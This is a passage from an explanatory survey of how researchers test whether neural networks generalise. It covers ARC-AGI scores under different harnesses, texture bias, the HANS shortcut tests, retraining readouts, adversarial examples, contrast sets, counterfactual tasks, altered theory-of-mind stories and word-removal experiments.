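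All five networks failed the fourth test, which checked whether the parts caused the answer. Without information about layout, a readout should confuse a dax with classes that differ from it only in layout, but it still told them apart far more often than chance. The readout apparently relied on something other than what the probes had detected, the possibility Fodor and McLaughlin had raised.

Lovering and Pavlick leave the causal question open because their tool may be at fault. It removed only the most prominent direction in the representation that distinguished the layouts, and removing more directions damaged every concept at once. Alternatively, early layers may detect the parts and later layers may combine them into a single "dax" feature, which the readout then uses. Probes could identify the parts at earlier layers than the whole classes, which fits this explanation. But on individual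 pictures, mistakes about the parts mostly didn't predict mistakes about the class until the last layer. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree even if they depend on the same information.

### ARC-AGI

The tests so far recombine properties or words. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, recombines basic concepts into new tasks. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with one colour, and apply it to a new grid. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that each puzzle has a different rule, but the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles.

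People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version. Computers have now caught up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

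ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. A player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so solving every game does not guarantee 100%. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% and 100%, according to Faisal.

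### One model, two scores

The two setups use the same games but different harnesses, the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. These features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long.

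OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of GPT-6 Astra show a similar effect. That model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and always at least 96.7% with the adapted one.

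A standard score of 70.3% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could not work out the remaining games. The adapted harness only gave it better access to its own earlier reasoning, without adding rules or hints, and people who play the games remember their reasoning between moves. Retained reasoning also seems to meet Freeborn's conditions for counting an interface as part of the system, since OpenAI uses it in its ordinary products.

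The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down when it will have only its notes to rely on. ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to cope with these conditions, and a common interface makes comparisons between companies fairer. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Comparing that score with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, which came from a different setup, would mix differences between models with differences between setups.

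Good scores don't require the largest models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that uses an open model and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics card. The system plays short bursts of moves to test its guesses about a game, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so it can't be credited to the network alone.

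High scores in either setup are evidence of recombination only if the games are new. The scored games are private, but 25 others are public, and developers can practise on those or build similar ones. That resembles the practice Lake and Baroni gave their network. It limits how far the result generalises, although success still isn't trivial because each hidden game has its own rules. ARC Prize says the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

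GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games look a lot like the structured thoughts that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. Mechanism 8 keeps its name under two different operations. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls the notes vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but says the key question is how robust this ability is. The symbols are also in text that the model writes and then reads back. This leaves open whether its internal activity has the same kind of parts and whether they cause its moves, a question Lovering and Pavlick could not settle for much smaller networks.

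## Surface correlations and failure under small shifts

A small shift can make a system's performance collapse by breaking a surface correlation that the system was using. For example, a classifier that recognises cows in meadows but not on beaches may have been relying on the grass. Researchers often infer this kind of shortcut from the collapse alone, but the new inputs may instead be harder, or so unfamiliar in style that no rule learned in training would work on them. The most convincing experiments therefore work out which wrong answer a particular shortcut would produce, and then check whether the system gives that answer.

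### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture from pictures. Four standard image networks of the time did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks may have needed texture, but they had also not been trained on drawings, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors.

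The researchers then made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, but difficulty alone would not explain why the networks chose the texture more often.

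Networks trained on ImageNet have little need to use shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. When the patch network was trained and tested on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was 10.0%. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, so the original preference for texture came from the training data and not from the network's design.

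Texture is a less clear case of a surface correlation than grass, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant and stays with it when the background changes. A rule based on skin texture would fail on a bronze statue or a cartoon, but would work on most photographs of elephants.

It is also unclear how much a preference for shape helps with other shifts. Geirhos and colleagues report that the network trained on repainted pictures coped better with almost every distortion they tried, except blurring. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained this way scored 38.1% on a different collection of distorted photographs, slightly below an ordinary network's 39.8%. A third network, trained on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary photographs, scored 42.3%, although it chose shape only 20.5% of the time. A network's choice between conflicting cues therefore poorly predicts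 how well it will handle distorted pictures in which the cues agree.

### The word-overlap rule

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for shortcuts that models take in natural language inference. They suspected that models were using a simple rule: if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the second follows from the first. The rule gives the right answer for "The farmer and the vet laughed" and "The vet laughed", but the wrong one for "The farmer thanked the vet" and "The vet thanked the farmer".

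The models had learned the task from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The rule applied to 2,419 of these pairs and gave the right answer for 2,158, or about 89%. In 133 of the 261 pairs where it failed, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle them with another shortcut and still keep the rule.

The researchers built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The table shows the results for BERT, a leading language model of the time, with sentences invented here to illustrate each rule.

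| Rule: the second sentence follows if | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | The farmer thanked the vet. / The vet thanked the farmer. | 95% | 16% |
| it appears in the first as an unbroken run of words | The farmer near the vet laughed. / The vet laughed. | 99% | 4% |
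| it is a complete clause of the first | If the vet slept, the farmer laughed. / The vet slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs, while guessing on HANS would give 50%. Three other models did even worse overall than BERT on the HANS pairs where the rules fail. If the sentences had merely been confusing, accuracy should have fallen both when the second sentence followed from the first and when it did not. People recruited online found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were right 75% of the time when the second sentence followed and 77% when it did not. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

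McCoy and colleagues think BERT could probably represent the difference between who thanked and who was thanked. Earlier research had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They mainly blame the training data. To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to that data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in every category.

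BERT might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training without some of them. On sentences like "The farmer who thanked the vet saw the goat", from which it does not follow that the vet saw the goat, accuracy rose from 1% to 93% even though BERT had not trained on that template. But when the added pairs included only one kind of passive sentence, either those from which the second sentence followed or those from which it did not, BERT got every passive of the other kind wrong. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, giving every passive sentence the same answer.

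A result from a single trained network can also be partly luck. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary sentence pairs, but between 0% and 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the farmer and the vet. The versions differed only in the random starting values of the readout and the random grouping of the training examples, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Some learned to use grammatical structure, while others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. Failure on HANS is therefore evidence about one trained network, and another with the same design, data and ordinary test score may not fail.

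### Retraining the readout

Even when a collapse shows that a network's answers depended on a surface correlation, the network may still have learned the core feature. The Waterbirds networks described earlier had done so, since a new readout was enough to correct most of their errors. Kirichenko and colleagues call their way of replacing the readout deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network g ∘ r on the original pictures in the usual way.
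2. Discard the readout g and freeze the representation r, so that nothing in it can change.
3. Assemble a small balanced set from pictures that were not used in step 1, with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Train a new linear readout on this set, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero.
5. Repeat step 4 ten times with different balanced sets and average the resulting readouts.

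The table gives results for Waterbirds and three other tasks. Each group combines a correct answer with a misleading feature, such as a waterbird on land, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
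| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Natural language inference | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading feature usually predicts the correct label. A model that stops using that feature loses accuracy on the common combinations.

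Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to study group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. With new readouts, the group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinary network 91.1%. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from a better readout, and its representation was no better than the ordinary one.

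Texture bias is harder to remove by retraining only the readout. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this with an ordinary ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when they trained the entire network on those pictures.

### When retraining fails or misleads

A good score after retraining the readout does not show that the network learned the core feature from the biased data. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, and gave it a new readout trained on balanced bird pictures. It scored 88.2% on the worst group. Training the representation on Waterbirds too raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on a bigger dataset, which includes many of the same kinds of bird, the scores were 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds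 should not be the main measure of what a network learns from biased data. The other datasets they tried were better for this purpose, because training on them improved the representation of every network tested.

Training on biased data can even damage a representation. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) show in *Freeze then Train* that this depends on how reliably each feature predicts the training labels. Let c² be the variance of the noise in the link between the core feature and the label, and s² the same for the misleading feature. In their simple model, ordinary training gives the core feature the weight

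s² / (c² + s²).

This formula gave the cause X₁ its weight of 1/(σ² + 1) in the earlier numerical example. If the core feature is more reliable than the misleading one, it gets most of the weight, and a new readout can recover it. For instance, if c is half of s, the error after long training and a new readout is at most 1.25 times the lowest possible. If the misleading feature is more reliable, the representation contains only a faint trace of the core feature, and a new readout has to amplify the noise along with that trace.

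The researchers tested this on Waterbirds by mislabelling some of the birds. The background disagreed with the label in 5% of the training pictures in every condition. With no mislabelled birds, training on Waterbirds improved the retrained network's accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds by 1.8 percentage points, compared with using the ImageNet representation unchanged. With 10% of the birds mislabelled, it reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. As a remedy, they propose choosing part of the representation without looking at the labels and freezing it before training the rest. This raised accuracy in the 10% condition from 87.6% to 92.4%.

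A network may also not have had time to learn the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the right answer was the product of ten particular entries, and the product of four others agreed with it 90% of the time. The networks learned the simpler product first, which slowed their learning of the correct one.

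The reason is that training changes a network in proportion to its remaining errors. Let λ be how often the shortcut agrees with the right answer. A network that has learned only the shortcut will, at best, trust it with a confidence of λ. Its remaining error is then 1 − λ on the examples where the shortcut works, which make up a share λ of the data, and λ on the rest. The average is 2λ(1 − λ). A network without a shortcut would start with an error of ½ on every example, so the shortcut multiplies the initial push towards the core feature by

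4λ(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.9 the push is 36% of its normal strength, and at λ = 0.99 it is about 4%. Given unlimited new examples, the networks eventually learned the right answer perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. With limited data they generalised worse, and in a very small network, so many neurons may learn the shortcut that too few remain for the core feature.

Qiu and colleagues also found that different neurons had specialised in the two features, and that retraining the readout helped mainly by giving less weight to the shortcut neurons. Those neurons often persisted after the network had learned the core feature well. Accuracy on the shifted examples could therefore collapse to much the same level at different stages of training, at one because the network lacks the core feature and at another because the network underuses it.

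### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, in which a barely visible change to an input flips a classifier's answer, seem to be the extreme case of failure under a small shift. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They compared such classifiers to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data". Many researchers assumed that the networks had learned random quirks of their training pictures.

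Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. Each picture has a label y, which is either 1 or −1, and a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible change to each picture from an allowed set. Otherwise, it is non-robust.

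A feature can be very useful and yet fragile. A picture in the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number averages 0.01 above some baseline in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. Any single number is almost worthless as evidence. But the sum of all 3,072 is shifted by about 31, and its noise has a standard deviation of only about 11, so a classifier that uses the sum will be right about 99.7% of the time. If an adversary lowers every number in a cat picture by 0.02, the sum will indicate a dog as strongly as it had indicated a cat, and people would probably not notice the change.

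To find out whether networks use such features on real pictures, the researchers trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. For each training picture, they chose a new label at random and altered the picture slightly until the classifier gave it that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures.

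The small changes might have carried some visible information about the new labels. The response by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found a little of this leakage. A second version of the experiment makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the result. In this version the new label depended on the old one. For example, every dog was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs "cat" and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network was right 43.7% of the time. So it had learned something from the faint changes that also helps to identify unaltered animals.

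Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features and can't be used to train a good classifier. But networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features. Where these features are responsible, this helps explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs.

### What counts as "surface"

A change of location is enough to break the correlation between cows and grass. The features in the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, predicted the labels of new photographs and failed only when someone deliberately altered the picture. Ilyas and colleagues argue that features such as tails and ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. In their view, adversarial examples reflect a human choice about which pictures should count as similar.

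The experiment rules out random quirks of the training pictures, but it doesn't show that the features would work on pictures from other sources. The test pictures also came from CIFAR-10, and a grass detector also does well on new pictures from the collection it was trained on. A faint pattern that accompanies cats in CIFAR-10 might come from their fur, or from the way the collection's builders gathered and shrank the photographs.

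In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is evidence of where the light came from, but the camera produces it, and it isn't part of the scene. Non-robust features might likewise be products of how neural networks process images. They might also be real properties that people can't perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and may see vivid colours in plumage that looks drab to people.

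Buckner relates this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The puzzle is why we should expect the next emerald to be green when the evidence fits both descriptions equally well. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that had helped their ancestors survive. This is a reason to trust familiar features such as ears and tails, but it does not show that unfamiliar ones are unreliable.

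Buckner suggests two ways to identify artefacts. One is to train many different kinds of networks and check whether the same feature appears in all of them. The other is to change the feature and see whether other things in the world change too. If they do, the feature is probably real. Editing a lens flare out of an image, for example, does not move the sun. This second test is demanding, and Buckner allows that some sciences may have to settle for a pattern that holds across many situations. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may want the lens flare.

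A classifier's failure on an adversarial example is evidence that it uses features people don't use. To call those features surface correlations, a tester also needs evidence that they stop predicting the label in other ordinary conditions.

### When every model gets worse

We also learn little about one model from a drop in its accuracy if every other model drops too. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for well-known image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Nearly all the classifiers they tested did worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed almost the same. Miller and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern for many other shifts, where a model's accuracy on familiar data largely predicted its accuracy on the new data.

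This pattern provides a baseline for judging drops in accuracy. Suppose classifiers that score 90% on the old photographs typically score 80% on the new ones. A drop from 90% to 79% is then close to typical, and the new photographs may simply be harder. A drop to 50% needs a separate explanation, and reliance on a shortcut is a good candidate.

Izmailov and colleagues trained up to 78 networks on each of several datasets to test whether worst-group accuracy rises with average accuracy. It did for satellite images from different parts of the world, and roughly did for chest X-rays. The pattern partly broke down on Waterbirds, where many networks scored about 20% on the worst group regardless of their average accuracy. After the researchers retrained the readouts, worst-group accuracy rose with average accuracy on Waterbirds too, so the irregularity had come largely from how the readouts weighted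 the background. The 100 versions of BERT broke the pattern more sharply. Their ordinary scores were nearly identical, but their scores on swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

A shared drop does not show that the models aren't using shortcuts, though, because they may all have learned the same one. All four networks in the texture experiment preferred texture, and all four models first tested on HANS behaved as if they used word overlap. Controlled tests like these can still find a fault that every available model shares, because they compare a model's results on inputs where the suspected shortcut succeeds with its results on inputs where it fails, rather than comparing it with other models.

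In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of three small image networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered pictures. They point out that the version with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered pictures is not necessarily the best, because a version that was less accurate to begin with has less accuracy to lose. They also examined measures that researchers compute from the original pictures alone to predict how well a network will generalise. A measure that predicted the gap on ordinary test pictures did not necessarily predict it on altered ones.

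BERT and the networks in the texture experiment date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The tests of newer systems described earlier show that unusual settings still cause errors. But those tests varied the scene around an object, so they can't show whether newer models still rely more on texture than on shape.

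## Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and an ambulance takes the boy to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son." The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

Changing the car to a train in the surgeon riddle doesn't change the answer, "his mother". But if a tester leaves out the father's death and states that the surgeon is the boy's father, the right answer becomes "his father". In 2024, chatbot users shared conversations in which leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, still answered "his mother" to this edited version. These were individual conversations, so they don't show how often the models made the mistake.

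If a model answers the original question correctly, an edit has four possible outcomes:

| Edit | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the right answer (car to train) | Correct | Wrong, because an irrelevant detail affected the answer |
| Alters the right answer (the surgeon is the father) | Wrong, because a relevant detail had no effect | Correct only if the new answer is the right one |

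Suppose a program stores the riddle and gives the stored answer to anything that looks similar. It gets the train version right and the father version wrong. It would score 100% on a test made up only of edits like the train one. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of edit, it would score 50%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding unless the tester reported the score for each kind separately.

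The top row of the table tests invariance and the bottom row tests selectivity. Freeborn's robustness condition covers only the top row. The excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in image classifiers belongs in the bottom-left cell, with the surgeon riddle.

Edits that preserve the answer can also cause errors. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o reworded 100 exam questions in ways meant to keep the answers the same. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and GPT-4o was tested on questions it had reworded.

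### Contrast sets

Linguists have long compared words that differ by a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat", to find out which sounds affect meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the same idea to tests of language models. An expert takes a question from an existing test and makes small edits that usually change the right answer, and the edited questions form a contrast set. In one task, a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. A true sentence about two dogs facing each other becomes false when the expert changes "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three".

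The researchers made contrast sets for ten collections of questions and tested some of the best models of the time on them. In all ten, the models scored lower on the edited questions, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. They also measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model gets the original question and all its edited versions right. On the photograph task, the model scored 76.4% on the original questions and 61.1% on the edited ones, but its consistency was only 30.1%. A model that gave the same answer to every version of a question would have a consistency of zero wherever the edits changed the correct answer.

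A program that analyses grammar did even worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The program scored 95.7% on a standard collection of sentences, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Its answers apparently depended mostly on the words "demanded talks with" rather than on what followed.

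Greater difficulty explains at most part of the drop in the models' scores on the edited questions. The researchers tested one another on four of the collections, with nobody answering questions they had edited themselves. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals, and the models' scores fell further on all four.

### Counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the question the same and changed the rules for answering it. They write a task as f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of conditions under which the model has to answer. In base ten, 36 + 47 = 83. In base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, 36 + 47 = 84. The procedure of adding and carrying is the same, so a system that has learned it should manage both. A sum such as 12 + 13 would not work as a test because it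 is 25 in both bases.

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to add two-digit numbers step by step. It got 98.2% of the sums right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. They also checked whether it understood which base to use by asking which number comes next, such as 20 after 18 in base nine. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the gap. It scored 74.0% on sums in base 16, which is common in computing. The researchers see this link between accuracy and a base's familiarity as a sign of memorisation.

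With 16 worked examples in the prompt, however, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base ten. The model was therefore not merely reciting, and its low score without examples understates what it could do.

The researchers found similar gaps on most of their 11 tasks. In one task, GPT-4 had to judge whether the first four moves of a chess game were legal. It was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position but 53.6% of the time with the knights and bishops swapped, compared with 50% for guessing.

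New rules may also make a task harder for anyone. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and most people have never practised them. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could adapt given enough time. They tested models from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Altered stories about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a common test for children, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label, and the child has to say what Sam believes is in the bag. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such stories.

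Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the stories so that the familiar answer became wrong. In one of them, Sam no longer had good reason to believe that a bag contained chocolate, but GPT-3.5 still strongly favoured the answer that Sam believed it did.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
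| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But when Ullman asked about Mark, it gave a 99% probability that Mark also thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it.

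GPT-3.5 also responded to a change that should have made no difference. When Ullman asked what Sam loved eating in the story with the transparent bag, the model correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. In an earlier version of the prompt, an accidental extra space between two sentences had made it favour chocolate, by 53% to 39%.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had altered only two of 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails. Ullman had argued that some failures deserve more weight than an average gives them. If a machine gets 100 simple products right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably has not learned a general method of multiplication. The argument is good if the failure shows that the method is missing, but a machine may have the method and fail at some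 other step.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for such a step by giving 14 stories with transparent containers to GPT-4 and collecting 20 answers to each. It was right about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options, so the label was systematically misleading it. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Accuracy was only 27% when the last addition was instead that she recognised what was written on the label, so the extra length alone does not explain the improvement.

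Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. If so, the model had a gap in its common sense about seeing, but it might still be able to reason about beliefs. However, the added sentence nearly gives away the answer, so the improvement is only limited evidence that the model can reason about beliefs.

Ullman's paper doesn't report any tests of the altered stories on people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* calls it an assumption that such changes do not matter to humans. The contrast-set tests are more convincing on this point because people answered the edited questions too.

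Ullman's stories may be in the training data of later models, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones based on the same principles. They found that models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, were more robust to altered stories and prompts. They think these models find the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds.

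### Removing words the answer depends on

A tester can also remove the information a question depends on. In the natural language inference pair "A cow is standing on the beach" and "There are no cows on the beach", the second sentence contradicts the first. Removing the nouns leaves "A is standing on the" and "There are no on the". A reader can no longer tell what the right answer is, so this edit fits neither row of the table. A model that still answers "contradiction" may have memorised the pair, or it may be using a leftover cue such as "no".

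Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to tell these explanations apart using eight language models and some older networks trained specifically for the task. They measured how much of a system's above-chance performance survived an edit:

R = 100 · (s_edited − c) / (s_original − c),

where s is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. RoBERTa, one of the older networks, scored 87.8% on the collection MNLI and had an R of 72 without nouns. Since guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, it was still right about 73% of the time.

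Removing words also pushed some models towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs with the nouns removed, which reduced its R to 22. The researchers corrected for this preference, which raised its R to 49. They made the same correction for other models when they had access to the scores behind the answers.

The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, a collection whose writers had tried to fool strong models, which leaves fewer easy cues.

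| Edit and systems | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| No nouns, systems that answer directly | 36 to 72 | 14 to 29 |
| No nouns, Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |
| Shuffled words, four open models | 32 to 52 | at most 27 |

Every system that answered directly kept at least one and a half times as much of its performance on MNLI as on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasoned before answering, was the only system that did not, but the researchers tested it on only 400 pairs from each task and could not correct for any bias toward one label. One model is also too few to show that reasoning caused the difference.

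MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation seemed a plausible explanation. The researchers searched the public training data of an earlier model in the OLMo family for text from MNLI and ANLI. They found 72% of the first sentences from one part of ANLI, but only 21% of those from MNLI. Pairs whose text appeared in the training data were not reliably more robust than the others.

The evidence for shortcuts was better. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 54.3% of MNLI right. When the researchers removed nouns, three of the language models lost less accuracy on the pairs this classifier could solve than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "no", accuracy fell more on those pairs than on the rest.

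To rule out memorisation, the researchers also made 368 new pairs, starting from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the second sentences. They imitated MNLI in 168 pairs and avoided its best-known cues in 148. The other 52 pairs came from revisions to Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only pairs on which every label matched.

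Without nouns, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (R between 50 and 75) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57). With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed for all seven models tested, with R between 42 and 59 on MNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74 on cue-free ones. None of the models could have memorised these pairs, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the robustness to cues in the way people wrote MNLI. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the new pairs had only one volunteer's label each and the cue-free sentences were longer. Memorisation may still have helped some commercial models, whose training data is not public, on MNLI itself.

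A model that uses a shortcut may still be able to do without it. On the unedited cue-free pairs, the eight models were right between 93% and 98% of the time. Prior knowledge can also make a model look robust. On a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions, models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages, most likely because they already knew many of the answers.

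### Replacing names and numbers

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) is a test that separates a model's prior knowledge from its ability to reason about a document. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, a method already used on mathematics problems. Rules kept the new versions coherent. For instance, if an accident had 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers also had to add up.

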